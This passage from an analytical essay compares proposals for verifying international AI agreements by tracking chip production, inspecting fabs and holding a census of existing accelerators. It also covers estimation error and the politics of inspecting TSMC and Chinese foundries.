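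The draft also exempts groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s. These could stay outside declared facilities, and governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sale. A thousand owners with 15 H100s each would hold 15,000 chips. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips, but a chip balance would still need an entry for them.

### Inspectors, cameras and custody records

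*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on inspectors to monitor fabs. They would visit to find out how many chips each fab makes and what kind, and could stay permanently if an agreement called for continuous monitoring. They would also take samples of finished and partly made chips to check for any required security features. The paper's precedent is chemical weapons inspections, in which inspectors tour a plant, plan the inspection, examine the site and review its records.

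Inspectors could also estimate the most chips a fab can make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Suppose that one machine exposes 150 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, and that each wafer needs 15 exposures on it. The machine can then process 200 wafers a day, or 73,000 a year. At the invented lot's rate of 36 accelerators per starting wafer, the limit is:

*73,000 × 36 ≈ 2.6 million accelerators a year*

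This would be a useful check on a small fab that made only AI chips. At TSMC the limit would be far too high, because most of the machines' time goes to phone and computer chips. TSMC could make hundreds of thousands of unrecorded accelerators without exceeding it. Wasil and colleagues also note that a country could hide manufacturing capacity from inspectors altogether.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, combines inspections, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check whether a fab has the capacity it claims and whether it is making or distributing chips without permission. Firms would also document each transfer of components and register their plants with a central verifier. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "High", with less than a year of preparation.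 They rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and component parts as "Medium", with one to three years of preparation, partly because many materials may not be specific to AI chips.

The "High" rating assumes strong political support for an agreement. Inspectors and cameras need little new technology, so the short preparation time is plausible for the equipment. That estimate doesn't include the time governments and companies would need to agree on which records inspectors may read, and the disputes over the US data requests of 2021 and 2023 suggest this could take longer.

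*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on chain of custody. A verifier would pick AI chips at random and check their declared locations and owners from manufacture to destruction. Inspections would support the declarations, perhaps with cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. Baker and colleagues call this "less technically demanding or complex" than their other methods using equipment outside the chip, such as devices that monitor network traffic. However, as in nuclear inspections, sampling would not show whether the list of chips was complete.

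Staff could help expose omissions from that list. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's masks normally requires software-enforced approvals and several layers of sign-off, which means many employees would know about the change. This would make it harder for a fab to secretly produce an unlocked version of an accelerator. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are less confident in employees as a source of evidence. They argue that when the stakes are high, a government could give the secret work only to loyal people and keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation.

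Harack and colleagues also explain that inspectors can't repeatedly examine every AI chip in data centres, because millions are already in use and the work would take too many people. They would reserve physical inspections for an initial check of each site, changes to its hardware, and random or challenge visits. This is an argument for counting chips where they are made. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres.

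Inspectors would learn more secrets in a fab than in a data centre. Harack and colleagues expect someone walking through a data centre to see little beyond the building's layout and its hardware. In a fab, a visitor can learn a good deal about the manufacturing process from which machines are used and how they are arranged.

The five proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Evidence about production | View of feasibility |
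|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspectors, estimates of fab capacity, sample chips | Depends on the host country's permission |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors, cameras, interviews, audits, custody documents | "High", under one year, for fab monitoring |
| Baker and colleagues | Chain of custody, checked on random samples | "Less technically demanding" than related methods |
| Harack and colleagues | Production tracking and fab inspections | Rules on computing in data centres could be verifiable after five years of serious effort |
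| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Tracking of every new chip, by methods still to be chosen | Production stops where tracking is not feasible |

### Why smaller thresholds favour production control

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Only two, by Harack and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, include both production tracking and fab inspections. Four include tracking but not fab inspections: the draft treaty, Baker and colleagues' report, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Building the Pause Button* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Wasil and colleagues' proposal includes fab inspections but not tracking, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, includes neither.

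These categories depend partly on wording. Koopmanschap and Barten do not list the draft treaty as requiring fab inspections, although its unwritten annex could well require them. They also do not list Wasil and colleagues' proposal as tracking production, although its inspectors would visit fabs partly to count output. Even so, the comparison shows that most of the proposals assume someone will know how many chips leave the factories, while fewer than half would send inspectors there.

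Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: bringing new chips into monitored facilities, finding existing chips in hidden facilities, and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules. They consider what happens to each task as dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power. An agreement would have to lower the threshold of computing power above which it requires monitoring, and smaller sites would begin to matter.

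Small sites are much harder to find, as their estimates show:

| Computing power of hidden site | Electricity use | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

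Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s is based on this one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make data centres harder to find, and they cannot rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100s.

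Tracking new chips does not depend on site size in the same way, because an inspectorate follows each chip from a known factory, whether the chip ends up in a group of 100 or 100,000. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production at the few plants involved. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become feasible only if much simpler chips are enough to break the rules. Even then, a fab should be easier to find than the small data centres its chips would fill.

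Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a lower threshold makes theft in transit more useful, because a thief needs fewer chips. Errors in the production record also matter more at a lower threshold. If a country makes 500,000 accelerators a year and its record misses 1 per cent, 5,000 are unaccounted for. That is too few for one site of 10,000 but enough for 50 sites of 100. Production control is therefore reliable at a low threshold only if the record is nearly complete, which they assume when they describe every chip as tracked.

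### A census of existing chips

If production control worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The draft treaty would start by giving each government 120 days to locate its groups of chips above the 16-H100 limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Each government would then update its register at least every 90 days.

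Makers' records could provide the list against which to check those registers. Scher and Thiergart note that the small number of companies that produce AI chips could help locate many of the existing ones. The census might work like this:

1. Foundries, packagers and designers list the accelerators they have made, by model and identifier.
2. Designers and distributors add the first buyer of each chip from their sales records.
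3. Owners declare the chips they hold, and inspectors read a random sample of identifiers.
4. The inspectorate compares the lists and asks the last known holder about each missing chip.

Scher and colleagues would add legal reporting requirements, interviews with people who build data centres, and police investigations of suspected smuggling. They also mention a staged version, in which governments declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would let inspectors start with the largest sites but give governments more time to hide smaller groups of chips.

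The main weakness of such a census is that governments could press companies to falsify their records. An omission from the first list would be particularly serious, because nobody would ask who had bought the missing chips. A government could also order a distributor to report a false buyer, or help an owner claim that chips had broken before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that domestic consolidation may give too little assurance if a country deliberately undermines it, and they would supplement it with intelligence gathering and challenge inspections.

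Records of past production still have some advantages, because companies made them before there was a treaty to evade and several firms hold matching entries. But inspectors could no longer examine most of the physical evidence. The factory has probably crushed its failed dies, and a sealed counter installed at the exit now would not count past output.

Reconstructing past production mostly means comparing old documents, but inspectors could monitor future production as it happens by watching factory exits, copying messages from the machines and keeping the rejects. A government planning to cheat would know about these checks and could prepare false entries from the start, so inspectors would need to control what enters the record.

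The two counts also have to meet on the same date. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase by about 35 per cent during the 120 days of the census:

*2.5^(120/365) ≈ 1.35*

If factory monitoring began only when the census ended, about a quarter of the stock on that day would have come from the unmonitored months. It would be safer to begin monitoring on the first day of the agreement and count only chips made before then in the census. Each die or package that was half-finished on that first day would then need an entry in either the census or the monitoring records, but not both.

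### How exact the count must be

Governments might not need factory records if intelligence agencies could estimate production well enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks intelligence estimates accurate to within 5 per cent would suffice for a minimal deal. But published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about half, so outsiders seem to be far from that accuracy for the country where it matters most.

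The strength of this reply depends on what the 5 per cent refers to. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 accelerators. If the true figure were half that, the error would be 400,000 chips. But Huawei's chips are slower than an H100. At the average performance in Epoch's estimates, 400,000 of them equal about 230,000 H100s, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. An error of this size is very large for a limit on China's own production but small for a limit on its share of the world's computing power.

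Intelligence agencies may already have much more accurate estimates of Huawei's output than the published ones, because they can intercept messages, recruit employees and obtain shipping records. Harack and colleagues point out that governments verified nuclear weapons agreements by their own means until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, a precedent that supports Greenblatt's position.

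They nevertheless doubt that intelligence alone would be enough for many AI agreements. A country can make an accurate source useless by improving its security, and not every government has good spies. An agency may also withhold evidence of a violation to protect its source. In a dispute over missing chips, the accusing government might then know the right number but be unable to convince anyone else.

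The rules of the agreement matter even more than the source of the estimate. Five per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 is about a million H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which their draft agreement starts to require monitoring. At the same efficiency, a million H100s would take about 17 minutes to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training. No one could use a million chips that efficiently on such a short task, but at one hundredth of the efficiency the training would still take only 28 hours.

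An estimate with a 5 per cent margin of error would be too imprecise to enforce that ban. It might be enough for a deal meant only to stop either country from secretly building a much larger stock than the other, because a hidden 5 per cent would not change the balance much. An agreement could also use both kinds of evidence. If China declared 800,000 accelerators from its factory records and a US estimate with a 5 per cent margin agreed, Washington could conclude that any omission was probably no larger than about 40,000 and use inspections to look for smaller ones.

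### Access to TSMC and to Chinese fabs

The draft treaty gives special weight to independent checks by the United States and China, so each would presumably want to inspect the factories that supply the other. For China, the most important would be TSMC's, which are mostly in Taiwan. Inspecting them would require authorisation under Taiwan's National Security Act and waivers from TSMC's customers.

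Taiwan might well refuse to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. Inspectors from a third country or an international body would be easier to accept. The IAEA has already inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for decades, although Taiwan is not a member. China would then have to trust the inspectors' report on a company that depends heavily on American customers.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes logic dies for Huawei. The Chinese government could order both companies to cooperate with monitoring, or refuse on their behalf. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Even if that ban did not apply to a treaty inspectorate, SMIC would be unlikely to open its production records without Beijing's permission.

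China would have reason to fear that inspectors were collecting information for US export controls. SMIC's yields would show Washington how well the controls were working, and a list of its machines and spare parts would show which suppliers to restrict next. Inspectors could still work out the yield if they counted finished packages and rejects instead of reading process data, so China might insist that only a joint team see both counts.

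The United States would worry more about omissions, because Beijing could order SMIC and a Chinese memory maker to falsify their records together. Inspectors would also need a count of Huawei's old stocks of foreign memory and TSMC dies before they could check its production figures against current deliveries.

Foreign equipment makers could provide some independent evidence about Chinese fabs. The Dutch company ASML knows which lithography machines it has sold to China and when it serviced them, so inspectors could at least ask SMIC to account for each one. ASML's records would not cover Chinese-made machines, and the number of machines would give only an upper limit on the number of AI chips.

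Article VI would require a fab that refused acceptable monitoring to stop making AI chips. This rule would affect the two sides differently. If Taiwan refused, production of nearly all the leading accelerators made outside China would stop, while a Chinese refusal would mainly affect Huawei and other domestic designers. Each government would have a motive to call the other side's monitoring inadequate, especially if its own supply was safe. Inspectors would also have to verify that the fab had stopped. Because it could keep making phone chips on the same machines, they would need to enter the building or examine its output.
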